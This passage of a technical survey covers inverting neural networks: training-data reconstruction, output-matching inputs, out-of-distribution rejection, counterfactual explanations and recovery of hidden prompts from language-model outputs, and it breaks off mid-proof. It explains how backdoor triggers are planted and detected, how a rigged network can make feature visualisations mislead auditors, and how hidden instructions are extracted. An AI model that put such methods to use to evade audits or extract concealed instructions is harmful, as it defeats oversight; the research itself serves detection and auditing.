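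Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks*, also use the network's weights from before training. They train a copy from those initial weights on a set of dummy images, then adjust the images until training on them produces the original network's final weights. They report that this was the first method to reconstruct most of the training samples of a ResNet. Their examples include networks trained on 50 and 120 images, with worse reconstructions for the larger set. Someone with only the finished model would usually lack the initial weights, unless training started from a public pretrained model.

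### Is it safe to share model weights?

A classifier's weights can reveal training examples. The clearest reconstructions come from networks trained on at most a few hundred images, and the evidence is much weaker for networks trained on tens of thousands. But small training sets are common. A hospital might train a small classifier on a few hundred scans, using features from a large pretrained model. *Privacy Preserving Properties of Vision Classifiers* cites earlier work that reconstructed training data in the feature space of such models, including CLIP.

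Anyone who owns the training data can run a reconstruction method before releasing a model and check whether the results are closer to the training images than to an equally large set of similar images the model never saw. Closer results mean the model is leaking information about particular examples, though a stronger attack might still succeed when this test finds no leak. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. Its guarantee holds regardless of the attack, but it usually makes the model less accurate.

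## What can matching inputs show about a model?

Matching inputs can show how a classifier behaves as well as what it learned from. What they show depends mainly on the target, since different targets answer different questions:

| Target | Question |
|---|---|
| A series from the current output to another class | Which changes count as evidence for the other class? |
| A tie between two classes | What does an ambiguous input look like? |
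| Equal probability for every class | What can the model not place at all? |
| Near-certainty, for an input far from the training data | Is the model confident without good reason? |
| Any of these, measured by distance from a reference | How sensitive is the output to small changes? |

### One digit, several targets

Suppose a digit classifier is given a handwritten 4 that is open at the top. In this invented example, it gives 4 a probability of 0.95, 9 a probability of 0.04, and each of the other digits 0.00125. The targets below move probability between 4 and 9 and keep the other probabilities fixed. Every search starts from the same image.

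| Target for 4 and 9 | Log-odds of 4 against 9 | Distance from reference | Matching image |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0.95, 0.04 | 3.17 | 0 | The original, open at the top |
| 0.75, 0.24 | 1.14 | 1.0 | The two uprights lean together |
| 0.495, 0.495 | 0 | 1.6 | A faint stroke almost joins them |
| 0.24, 0.75 | −1.14 | 2.2 | The stroke joins them |
| 0.04, 0.95 | −3.17 | 3.2 | The stroke is as dark as the rest |

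The gap closes while the digit's slant and thickness stay the same, so this classifier evidently relies on the gap to tell a 4 from a 9. A search for the label "9" would have returned only an image just past the point where the classifier gives 4 and 9 equal probability, without the steps before and after it.

The distances are easier to compare when the outputs are expressed in log-odds rather than probabilities. Here the log-odds change by about 2 per unit of distance throughout the series. If one step had covered far more distance for the same change in log-odds, the classifier would be less sensitive there.

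The distance to the tie, 1.6, is about how far an image moves when ten pixels each change by half the range from black to white. If the tie were only 0.2 away, changing every pixel by less than two of the 256 levels would be enough to reach it, and nobody would see the difference. A search on a deep network may miss the nearest match, so the distance it finds is only an upper limit. A short distance therefore proves that the classifier is sensitive, but a long one doesn't prove that it is robust.

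If the target gives every digit a probability of 0.1, all nine log-odds must be zero, and the matching image might be a grey smudge. Another search starts from random noise and targets a probability of 0.999 for 9. If it succeeds and the image contains nothing like a 9, the classifier's confidence is unjustified.

### Sampling realistic inputs

An input can match a target perfectly and still be one that the classifier would never meet in use. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Bayes-TrEx*, deal with this by sampling inputs that are both realistic and close to the target. With $p(x)$ for how likely an input is under some model of the data, they sample from

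$$p(x \mid q) \;\propto\; p(x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|f(x) - q\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Because the exact level set normally has zero volume, the sampler needs a tolerance $\sigma$, which they set to 0.05.

In practice, the sampler varies a short list of numbers $z$, which a generator turns into an image. In the simplest version, it makes a small random change to $z$ and always accepts the change if the new image is more probable under the formula. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old one. For example, if two images are equally realistic and their outputs miss the target by 0.05 and 0.10, the sampler accepts a move from the first to the second about 22% of the time. Sometimes accepting a less probable image lets the sampler explore many matches instead of settling on one.

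Booth and colleagues' method accepts a full target distribution, within the tolerance, and uses no reference input, but it needs a generator, so it can't work from the classifier's parameters alone. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they trained generators on the datasets. For CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, they used the rendering program as the generator. Sampling took about 39 minutes for 2,000 MNIST steps and 31 minutes for 500 CLEVR steps on one graphics card.

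A 2020 forerunner, *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, defined the tolerance differently. It treated the target as a draw from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the classifier's output, with a parameter that controls how tightly the draws cluster. The method needed no gradients, so it could work with any classifier that returns probabilities.

Its clearest test used drawings of a triangle on top of a rectangle, either a wide "house" or a narrow "rocket". For a target of (0.5, 0.5), the average confidence was 51.0%. Some of the matching drawings had proportions between a house and a rocket, as expected. Others were extreme shapes, such as a very low rectangle, that resembled neither. An even split can mean that an input has features of both classes or of neither, and one can't tell which from the output distribution alone.

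The forerunner's results on MNIST were less precise than they look, because the deviation was averaged over all ten digits. The target was 0.46 each for 8 and 9 and 0.01 for every other digit, and the average deviation per class was 7.66% with one generator and 5.31% with another. An output of 0.84 for 8 and 0.08 for 9, with the rest on target, would be far from a tie but would deviate by only 7.6% on average. Bayes-TrEx came much closer when it targeted a tie between 1 and 7, with average probabilities of 0.49 and 0.49 and standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03.

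### What the ties and series revealed

For every pair of digits and every pair of clothing types, Booth and colleagues searched for images that the classifier would rate as equally likely to be either one. Some searches failed, including the one for 0 and 7, which look very different. A person could easily name the digit in some of the images they did find.

They also sampled images for series of targets that shifted probability from one class to another in steps of 0.1. As the target moved from 8 to 9, the lower loop shrank towards a single stroke. From T-shirt to trousers, two separate legs appeared even when trousers had a target probability of only 0.1, and most of the images in between had short sleeves above two legs. These images suggest that the classifier uses legs and sleeves to identify these classes, though the generator also limits which mixtures can appear.

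The match was looser near the ends of a series. When the target was 0.9 for 8 and 0.1 for 9, the average probabilities were 0.926 and 0.039. These errors are small in probability, but they raise the log-odds from 2.2 to about 3.2. A tolerance set in log-odds would treat the ends and the middle of the series more evenly.

For the uniform target over all ten digits, the samples were blurry and unrealistic. In the earlier work, they often looked like several faint digits laid over one another. Booth and colleagues point out that even a person would struggle to write a digit that could equally be any of the ten. The generator also has only five adjustable numbers, while the target sets nine log-odds, so usually none of its images will match the target exactly.

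#### When the sampler finds nothing

The ties came from a variational autoencoder, a type of generator that tends to make blurry images. The sampler rarely found ties with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which makes sharper images. Either the sampler was failing, or the classifier was confident about nearly every sharp digit.

Booth and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to split its probability equally between each digit and the next one up. With the same kind of GAN, the sampler now found these ties between neighbouring digits. This is good evidence that the sampler worked and that the ordinary classifier gave few ambiguous outputs on sharp digits. The ordinary classifier's confidence seems reasonable, since it was about 99% accurate. The sampler also found no ties for the CLEVR classifier, but that classifier was only about 60% accurate, so its lack of ambiguous outputs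 probably indicates overconfidence.

### Confident errors

To find realistic mistakes, Booth and colleagues removed one class from the generator and then searched for inputs that the classifier assigned to that class with near-certainty. Any such input is misclassified, provided the generator can't produce the missing class. The CLEVR program guarantees this because it never draws the removed shape.

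In one scene with only cylinders and cubes, the classifier was 97.1% confident that there was exactly one sphere. A saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect an output, highlighted a small red cylinder. When the researchers removed the cylinder and rendered the scene again, the confidence fell to 0.1%. In another scene, the classifier was 93.5% confident that there was one cube, although there were none. Removing a red metal cylinder reduced this to 29.0%, while removing any other object left it at 68.5% or more. These checks are convincing because they change one object at a time and measure the effect, instead of relying on the saliency map.

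On MNIST, the classifier classified some very thin 8s as 1s and some stretched 9s as 4s. On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier mostly confused similar classes, such as sneakers and ankle boots, but it also often classified chunky shoes as bags. The sampler found no other items misclassified as trousers. The ordinary test sets contained few confident errors, most of which were labelling mistakes, so sampling found cases that a standard evaluation would have missed.

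The same approach can test a classifier on classes that were not in its training data. Booth and colleagues trained a classifier on the digits 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9, and a generator on the other five. For each of the classifier's classes, they found images of the other digits that it assigned to that class with an average confidence of about 99%. Among these images, it labelled the 7s as 0, 1 or 9 without an obvious pattern. The CLEVR classifier confidently labelled cones, a shape it was not trained on, as cubes.

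Booth and colleagues also compared two classifiers trained on house numbers and tested on handwritten digits. One had been adapted to handwriting using unlabelled MNIST images. Adaptation raised overall accuracy from 61% to 71%, but on images sampled for high confidence, the adapted classifier was right 72% of the time and the unadapted one 80%. The researchers conclude that adaptation made the classifier more overconfident. The evidence is thin, since they labelled only 100 images per classifier and an eight-point gap could easily arise by chance.

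#### Confidence far from the data

Inputs that a classifier gets confidently wrong are easier to find without a model of realistic data. In *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) replaced the mixed targets of their network-inversion generator with plain labels. They generated images for all ten classes of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Small convolutional classifiers for these datasets were almost perfectly confident about the generated images, though the images looked nothing like the training data.

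The paper shows sample images with their confidence scores but gives no averages or success rates, so we know that such counterfeits exist but not how common they are. Their existence isn't surprising, because softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, with no "none of these" option, and an image with no recognisable digit can still produce one logit far above the others.

A counterfeit is enough to show that a classifier can be highly confident about unfamiliar data. But the Bayes-TrEx sample of a cylinder classified as a sphere is usually more worrying for someone deciding whether to use the classifier, because an ordinary scene could contain such a cylinder.

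### Using inverted inputs to reject unfamiliar ones

One remedy is to give the classifier an extra "garbage" class and use inverted images as examples of it. *Network Inversion and Its Applications* introduced the idea, and Suhail, Shaik and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested it on four datasets. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fill the garbage class with random noise and train the classifier for one pass through the data.
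2. Train a generator to invert the current classifier, and generate images for every class.
3. Add these images to the garbage class, and give each class a weight in the loss to correct for its size.
4. Train the classifier for another pass, and repeat.

The classifiers assigned between 76.6% and 90.2% of the images from the other three datasets to the garbage class. Their accuracy on their own test sets was between 84.5% and 98.1%.

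Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025), in *TIE*, refined the method by adding only uncertain images to the garbage class. They measure uncertainty by how evenly the output distribution spreads over the $m$ classes, including the garbage class. Their formula simplifies to

$$U(p) = \frac{m}{m-1}\Big(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\Big),$$

which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for a uniform one. With ten digits and a garbage class, an output of 0.9 for one digit and 0.1 for another has an uncertainty of about 0.20. An inverted image goes into the garbage class if its uncertainty exceeds the average for the training images by more than half a standard deviation.

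Across six datasets, the refined classifiers put between 80.1% and 99.4% of unfamiliar images into the garbage class, compared with 22.7% to 46.9% for classifiers whose garbage class contained only the original noise. For a model trained on MNIST and tested on Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 89.5% and 23.4%. Accuracy on familiar images was also slightly higher on every dataset. This is strong evidence that classifiers learn much more from inverted images than from noise.

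The first two papers also report that the least confident familiar image still had higher confidence than the most confident unfamiliar image that escaped the garbage class. If so, a simple threshold would catch everything that remained. The later results don't bear this out. Suhail and colleagues set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then measured how many of the escaped images it also accepted. For the MNIST model, a threshold on $U$ accepted 45.5% of the escaped SVHN images, when a clean gap would have made this zero. (They removed the garbage class from the output before this test, which may account for some of the difference.)

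A threshold on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training classes, accepted only 0.04%. The features evidently contained information about unfamiliarity that the output distribution had lost. But for the CIFAR-10 model, the best of four scores still accepted about 66% of the CIFAR-100 images that had passed the first stage. Since 16.4% of all CIFAR-100 images had passed that stage, about 11% would pass both.

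None of these methods is data-free, because they retrain the classifier on its original data, and they repair a model instead of explaining it.

### Searching for hidden backdoors

A backdoor, or trojan, is unjustified confidence that an attacker plants in a classifier. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training images and labels those images as a class of their choice. The trained classifier works normally until the trigger appears, then returns the attacker's class. Ordinary tests won't find the backdoor, but inversion might, because adding the trigger is a small change to the input that makes the classifier nearly certain of the attacker's class.

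Every ordinary classifier has adversarial patterns that change its output, so a search over pixels for such a pattern will usually find one whether or not the classifier has a backdoor. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) described an early data-free detector that started from a noise image and searched for a change that maximised the activity of the network's neurons, because triggers tend to produce unusually strong activity in some of them.

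Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, search with a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into an image by removing a little noise at each step. For a source class $s$ and a target class $t$, they change the average result of each step from $\mu$ to

$$\tilde\mu = \mu + \Sigma\,\nabla_x \ln\frac{f_t(x)}{f_s(x)} + \eta.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the step's covariance and $\eta$ is random noise, which shrinks as the search proceeds. The middle term follows the gradient of the log-odds of $t$ against $s$, so it moves the image towards the target class. After 50 steps, the method keeps the image as a candidate trigger if the classifier gives $t$ a high enough probability, such as 0.95. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times.

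#### Telling a trigger from an adversarial pattern

DISTIL has three safeguards against adversarial patterns. The diffusion model favours patterns that could appear in an image over pixel-level speckle. The extra noise disrupts patterns that work only when every pixel has exactly the right value. The third safeguard is a transfer test, which adds the candidate $\delta$ to other images $x'$ of the source class and computes the average of

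$$f_t(x' + \delta) - f_s(x' + \delta).$$

If the candidate gives the target class an average probability of 0.90 and the source class 0.05, its score is 0.85. If the averages are 0.20 and 0.70, the score is −0.50. Whether the method reports a backdoor depends on the highest score over all pairs of classes.

The reasoning is that a trigger should transfer better across images than a pattern that exploits an accidental weakness, because the attacker trained the classifier to respond to the trigger on many different images. The difference is only one of degree, since some adversarial patterns also work on many images. On clean models, DISTIL's candidates looked like unstructured noise, as Mirzaei and colleagues had expected.

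DISTIL's search uses none of the classifier's training data, but its default diffusion model was trained on about 64 million other images. The transfer test also needs clean images of the source class, and the experiments allowed about 1% of the clean data for this. DISTIL has no reference input, and it maximizes one log-odds value instead of targeting a full output distribution.

#### Results

Mirzaei and colleagues tested DISTIL on two collections of models. On BackdoorBench, with eleven kinds of attack on each of three image datasets, it told clean from backdoored models with an average accuracy of 88.5%, 7.1 points above the best earlier method. On backdoored object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, it scored 63.7%, clearly better than the runner-up's 54.3% but still too unreliable for checking a single model.

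The other collection, TrojAI, has numbered rounds that mostly get harder. The table compares DISTIL with K-Arm, an earlier method that focuses its search on the most promising classes, and with two altered versions of DISTIL.

| TrojAI round | DISTIL | K-Arm | DISTIL without diffusion model | DISTIL without extra noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 83.1% | 91.3% | 74.5% | 81.9% |
| 1 | 82.9% | 90.0% | 73.0% | 80.5% |
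| 2 | 79.5% | 76.4% | 65.2% | 76.3% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 82.0% | 64.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 60.5% | 81.6% |
| 11 | 80.4% | 61.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |

K-Arm does better than DISTIL in three of the six rounds, and DISTIL's average is only about 1.4 points higher. DISTIL's advantage is greatest in round 11, where models have up to 130 classes and four triggers, some of which work only in a certain place or colour. The *DISTIL* paper calls these figures accuracies, but its supplement labels them areas under the ROC curve, which measure how well the scores rank backdoored models above clean ones. Random guessing would score 50% on that measure too.

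The altered versions show that the diffusion model is the most important safeguard. Replacing it with a search over pixels lowered the score by 9 to 24 points, even though that version also had clean images to guide its search. Removing the extra noise lowered the score by 1 to 4 points.

Testing every pair of classes took an average of 14.4 hours per model in round 11. A faster version tests each target class with only the source class whose features are least like it, which cuts the time to 0.2 hours. This version scored between 2 and 6 points lower in Mirzaei and colleagues' comparison, although they describe it as keeping the same detection power.

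A recovered trigger can also help remove the backdoor. Mirzaei and colleagues added the recovered triggers to clean images, kept the correct labels, and trained the classifier further on these images. For one standard attack on CIFAR-10, this reduced the trigger's success rate from 94.4% to 8.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 91.7% to 90.3%.

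## When can the explanation be trusted?

A bank's classifier refuses a loan application. Inverting it to a 0.7 probability of approval gives a changed application, with a salary €5,000 higher and one outstanding loan fewer. This result could support three different claims:

- about the output: the classifier gives the changed application a 0.7 probability of approval;
- about the model: the classifier relies on salary and outstanding loans when it judges real applicants;
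- about the world: an applicant who makes these changes will probably get the loan.

One forward pass can check whether the input produces the chosen output. It can't verify the claim about the model, because the search may have reached the target through an odd combination of features that no real applicant has. Even a correct claim about the model may not hold in the world. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) uses a similar loan example and points out that earning a higher salary takes time. By then the classifier may refuse the applicant because she is five years older, or the bank may have switched to another classifier.

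Auditors are sometimes looking for a false claim about the world, because it can expose a fault in the classifier. For example, if a boat classifier has learned to recognise fireboats by their water jets, adding a jet to a picture of a lifeboat raises the probability of "fireboat", even though the boat is still a lifeboat.

### Counterfactual explanation or adversarial example?

A common objection is that counterfactual explanations are just adversarial examples by another name. Searches for both minimise the same penalised objective. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal et al., 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent, and derives upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

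Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017, accepted that these resemble adversarial attacks but saw two differences. Attacks usually make tiny changes to many features, whereas a good explanation changes only a few. They also argued that an adversarial image isn't a "possible world", because it doesn't come from the space of real images. Browne and Swift reject both arguments in *Semantics and explanation* (2020). Changing a single pixel is often enough to fool an image classifier, and that change explains nothing even though it is as sparse as possible. Researchers have also printed adversarial images, photographed them with low-quality cameras and still fooled classifiers.

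Browne and Swift think the difference lies in what the features mean to people. A change in income is meaningful by itself, but a change in the redness of one pixel isn't. They suggest explaining image classifiers through their hidden units, if researchers can work out what those units respond to. An explanation could then be that the classifier would have answered "car" instead of "building" if its hubcap unit had been more active.

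Freiesleben objects that people can also attack a classifier through meaningful features, for example by claiming two extra pets on a loan form. On Freiesleben's view, an adversarial example must instead be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. An image classifier that is always right would therefore have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactual explanations, such as the image nearest to a given 3 that it labels as a 9. A counterfactual must also be the nearest input with the new output, whereas an attack only has to be near enough.

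This distinction is clearer, but applying it requires the correct label for the new input, which the search can't supply. Mixed targets are harder because an image that the classifier assigns a probability of 0.5 for 4 and 0.5 for 9 may have no correct label. In that case, one could ask people whether they find the image ambiguous.

An invisible change may also reflect something the model uses. Freiesleben describes a theory by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that adversarial examples come from the non-robust features mentioned earlier. If the theory is right, an invisible change can support a true claim about the model and still explain nothing to a person.

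### Different settings give different explanations

Suppose a linear model's log-odds of approval rise by 2 for each unit of income and by 1.5 for each unit of savings, and the target requires a total rise of 2.5. The nearest match depends on how one measures distance:

| Distance measure | Added income | Added savings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Euclidean | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1.25 | 0 |
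| Sum of absolute changes, savings at half cost | 0 | 1.67 |

All three changes produce exactly the same output. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the model ignores income, although income has the larger weight. The best response is to choose a measure that suits the purpose. An applicant may want the easiest change, while an auditor should look at several. Freiesleben considers it an open question how many equally good explanations to show, and which ones.

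A search that misses the nearest match can also include irrelevant changes. In another of Freiesleben's examples, two changed versions of an application both win approval, and the only difference between them is that one also changes the applicant's gender from female to male. The model ignores gender, but an applicant who saw only the version with that change would think it mattered. A simple safeguard is to restore each changed feature in turn and check whether the output changes.

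A search on a deep network can give different answers from different starting points, which does not happen in the linear softmax problem of Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada. Those answers can suggest different reasons for the same prediction.

The prior matters at least as much. A weak prior can hide what the model has learned because the search first reaches the target output by changing irrelevant pixels, as happened in the smile experiments by Thiagarajan and colleagues.

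A strong prior can add features to the explanation that the classifier doesn't use. If a generator learned from photographs in which blond people usually wear make-up, a search for "blond" might add make-up even though the classifier looks only at hair. In DISC, described earlier, the prior adds content by filling in missing pixels. One test is to repeat the search after replacing the classifier's weights with random numbers. If the make-up still appears, it probably comes from the generator.

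### What does a target of 0.7 mean?

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 0.7 for a class should belong to that class. Training doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a two-class model is overconfident, with log-odds always twice as large as they should be. A target of 0.7 requires log-odds of 0.85, but only about 60% of inputs with that output belong to the class. To find inputs that belong to the class 70% of the time, one would have to set the target to about 0.84.

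Miscalibration doesn't affect the claim about what the model outputs, and a series of targets still shows what raises or lowers this model's predicted probability. A tie between two classes has log-odds of zero, so doubling the log-odds doesn't move it. A tie is therefore less exposed to this kind of error than a target of 0.7, although a systematic bias toward one class would shift ties too.

Correcting the probabilities requires labelled examples, which the data-free setting rules out. Even a calibrated model is calibrated only on average, over inputs like those used to check it. A synthetic input may be unlike any of them, and Yin notes that softmax classifiers tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

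### Do synthetic images help people predict a model?

A correct explanation of a model should help people predict what the model will do with other inputs. No study seems to have tested this for inputs generated to make a model's output match a full target distribution. The closest evidence concerns feature visualisation, which uses activation maximisation to show what a unit inside a network responds to.

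Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether seeing images that activate a unit helps people predict what else will activate it. The participants were 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers. They saw nine images that strongly activated one unit of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They then saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch in a different place, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time.

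With synthetic images, the crowdworkers chose correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw no example images. They did equally well, scoring between 66% and 67%, with real photographs that strongly activated the unit, with a mixture of real and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Always choosing the copy that left the main object more visible would have scored about 63%. The researchers, who knew the task well, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers.

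Synthetic images therefore helped a little, but no more than ordinary examples. Matching inputs might do better, because a viewer can compare each one with its reference and see what changed. The task may also have underestimated what people learned, because its fixed-size patches couldn't isolate small features. A similar test of matching inputs should include a group that sees only real examples.

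Asking people whether they like an explanation is a weaker test. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate how accurate, understandable, plausible, detailed and satisfying they found 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They compared these ratings with seven automatic measures, including the number of changed features, the size of the change, the distance from the training data and whether a second model agreed.

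The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining more measures didn't reliably improve predictions of the ratings. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. It also used tables of features instead of images. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will find an explanation good because its distance is small. High ratings wouldn't show that an explanation can be trusted, since people can be satisfied with a false one.

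### Can someone make the images mislead?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone who controls a network's weights can choose what its feature visualisations look like. They added a small circuit that distinguishes natural photographs from the synthetic images that arise during a search. The circuit passes on the signal of the original unit, such as one for feathers, when the input is a photograph, and that of another unit, such as one for doughnuts, when it is synthetic. The search then produces a doughnut, although the altered unit still responds to feathers in real photographs.

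The detector was 99.49% accurate on held-out images. When the researchers altered every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which used no detector, made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly identical visualisations with no change in accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues again tested feature visualisation, starting from noise. A search that starts from a real photograph would be harder for such a detector to identify, at least in its first steps. But the experiment shows that a model can work well on real images and still give misleading search results, which matters if a company supplies the model that an auditor is inspecting.

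They also tested an unaltered InceptionV1, comparing the activations from a synthetic image of each class with those from real photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity increased only in later layers. A synthetic "cat" can therefore produce the right output through quite different processing from a photograph of a cat. One could run the same test on matching inputs by comparing them with real photographs that have similar output distributions.

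The same paper proves that even someone who knows exactly which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest values can't, in general, predict whether a new input's value will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This holds for neural networks and even for convex functions. Likewise, an input that produces the chosen output distribution shows how the classifier responds to that input but, without further assumptions, not how it responds to others. The theorem only rules out a guarantee that covers every possible network, so pictures may still be useful for a particular one. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

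### Tests with planted shortcuts

Models with a known fault provide the best evidence about whether counterfactual images reveal what a model uses. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) added a mark like a copyright tag to face photographs so that it tended to appear with smiles, and trained a ResNet-18 to detect smiling. They then used four methods to search for images that changed the prediction.

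They checked each successful image on a second model they had trained from a different random start to copy the first. They also retrained the original classifier on the images, with correct labels from a simulated user, and measured what share of its errors disappeared on test images without the misleading link.

| Method | Changed the prediction | Of these, also changed the second model's prediction | Errors removed by retraining |
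|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| SCE (their own) | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |

DiME looks almost as good as SCE when evaluated only with the original classifier, but its images were nearly useless for repairing the model. All four methods use a diffusion model as a prior. In a separate test on synthetic pictures of squares, removing this prior from SCE reduced the share of changes that carried over to the second model from 96.1% to 41.4%.

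Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that a meaningless pattern can transfer between models, so it can also fool a second classifier and score well. For a hair-colour classifier, 96.5% of SCE's successful changes carried over to a second classifier, compared with 82.7% for their new method, DiDAE. Yet retraining with SCE's images removed only 23.4% of the errors, and retraining with DiDAE's removed 35.5%. SCE had often added masks and textures to the faces. SCE still did better on the squares, where retraining removed 90.6% of the errors, against 77.0% for DiDAE.

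DiDAE changes one learned feature of an image at a time and uses a generator to draw the result. To test it, the researchers selected training photographs so that a classifier would learn to recognise fireboats by their water jets. DiDAE ranked the water jet first among 6,144 features. A simplified copy of the classifier predicted that changing this feature would change the label of 444 images. The real classifier changed its label for 109 of them, and in 92 of those cases the water-jet feature had moved in the intended direction. For another feature, checking the finished images reduced 309 predicted changes to 4.

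This is good evidence that the method can find a known shortcut, but the researchers had used the same water-jet feature to select the training photographs, which made it easier to recover. The first author also judged which features were misleading, and Bender and colleagues acknowledge that a blinded human study is still missing. Like SCE, DiDAE aims to change the label and needs a generator trained on images, so neither result applies directly to data-free inversion with a full target distribution.

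### What a study should report

None of the studies of full target distributions described so far reports all five checks below. Booth and colleagues came closest to the fifth with their deliberately ambiguous classifier. The first three checks need only the classifier and the reference input, while the last two need data to train other models. None of the five tests a claim about the world, which needs evidence from outside the model.

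1. The remaining divergence from $q$, measured by running the saved input through the original classifier. The largest error in log-odds should accompany it, because the divergence can be tiny even when a small probability is wrong by a factor of ten.
2. The distance from the reference, with the measure named, and the result of repeating the search with at least one other measure.
3. Agreement across starting points and priors. If eight of ten searches close the gap at the top of a 4 and two darken the background instead, the study should report both results.
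4. The output of a second classifier, trained from a different random start. The useful figure is how far its whole distribution moves towards $q$, since its label may not change at all. A failure here counts against the explanation more than a success counts for it, because meaningless patterns can transfer.
5. The result on a model with a planted shortcut, including how often the method finds it. The study should also run the method on a model without the shortcut, to see how often it "finds" one that isn't there.

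## Does the method carry over to language models?

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its text. Given a prompt, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. This output distribution has 50,257 entries for GPT-2 and 151,936 for Qwen-2.5. Inverting the model means finding a prompt that produces a chosen distribution.

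A prompt is made of discrete tokens, so it can't be adjusted in small steps the way an image's pixels can. Gradients can only help choose which tokens to try.

A language model's output can also carry far more information about the input. In the digit example, there were far more images than possible output lists. In the smallest GPT-2, the output depends on 768 internal numbers, which have up to about $10^{7398}$ combinations at 32 bits each, while there are only about $10^{4814}$ prompts of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens. Every prompt could therefore have its own output distribution, although this count doesn't prove that each one does.

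### Training a second model to recover the prompt

Companies often place hidden instructions before a user's text, and early researchers tested whether these could be recovered from a model's output. In *Language Model Inversion* (2024), Morris, Zhao and colleagues collected 2.33 million prompts and recorded the next-token probabilities that Llama-2 7B produced for them. They split each list of 32,000 log-probabilities into 42 pieces and trained T5, a text-to-text model, to reconstruct the prompt from them.

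This inverter recovered 27% of held-out prompts exactly, and many of its errors were close. For example, it turned a question about *Of Mice and Men* into one about *The Catcher in the Rye*, with that book's correct publication year. T5 evidently filled in missing details from its training, much as an image generator can add details that a classifier doesn't use.

Much of the information about a text is in the probabilities that the language model gives to very unlikely next tokens. When Morris and colleagues replaced one word of a text with a synonym, the divergence between the old and new next-token distributions shrank as more text followed the word, but many of the small probabilities still changed. Their inverter recovered the text poorly unless it had almost the whole distribution.

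In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts using the probabilities from several generated tokens instead of one. For programming prompts to Llama 2 Chat, this raised exact recovery from 17%, the best earlier result, to 60%. On a set of conversational prompts, exact recovery was only 13%.

Other inverters use the model's text instead of its probabilities, so they don't target a chosen output distribution. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that a model's internal representations already link prompts and responses in both directions. Their encoder turns responses into vectors, and the original model, with its weights frozen, decodes those vectors into a prompt. They first train the encoder to produce similar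 vectors for different responses to the same prompt, then train it to recover known prompts.

Across nine datasets, this method improved BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording, by an average of 4.77 points on a 100-point scale. It also needed 80% less data than earlier inverters to reach similar results. Feeding a response back into GPT-2 gave a BLEU score of only 4.75, so the encoder accounts for much of the method's performance. *PTP* (2026) trains an inverse model from scratch on text that the target model generates, so it doesn't need a large outside dataset.

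### Does every prompt have its own output?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. This hidden state is the list of numbers that the output layer turns into logits. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, the proof considers the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

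$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2.$$

1. This function is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
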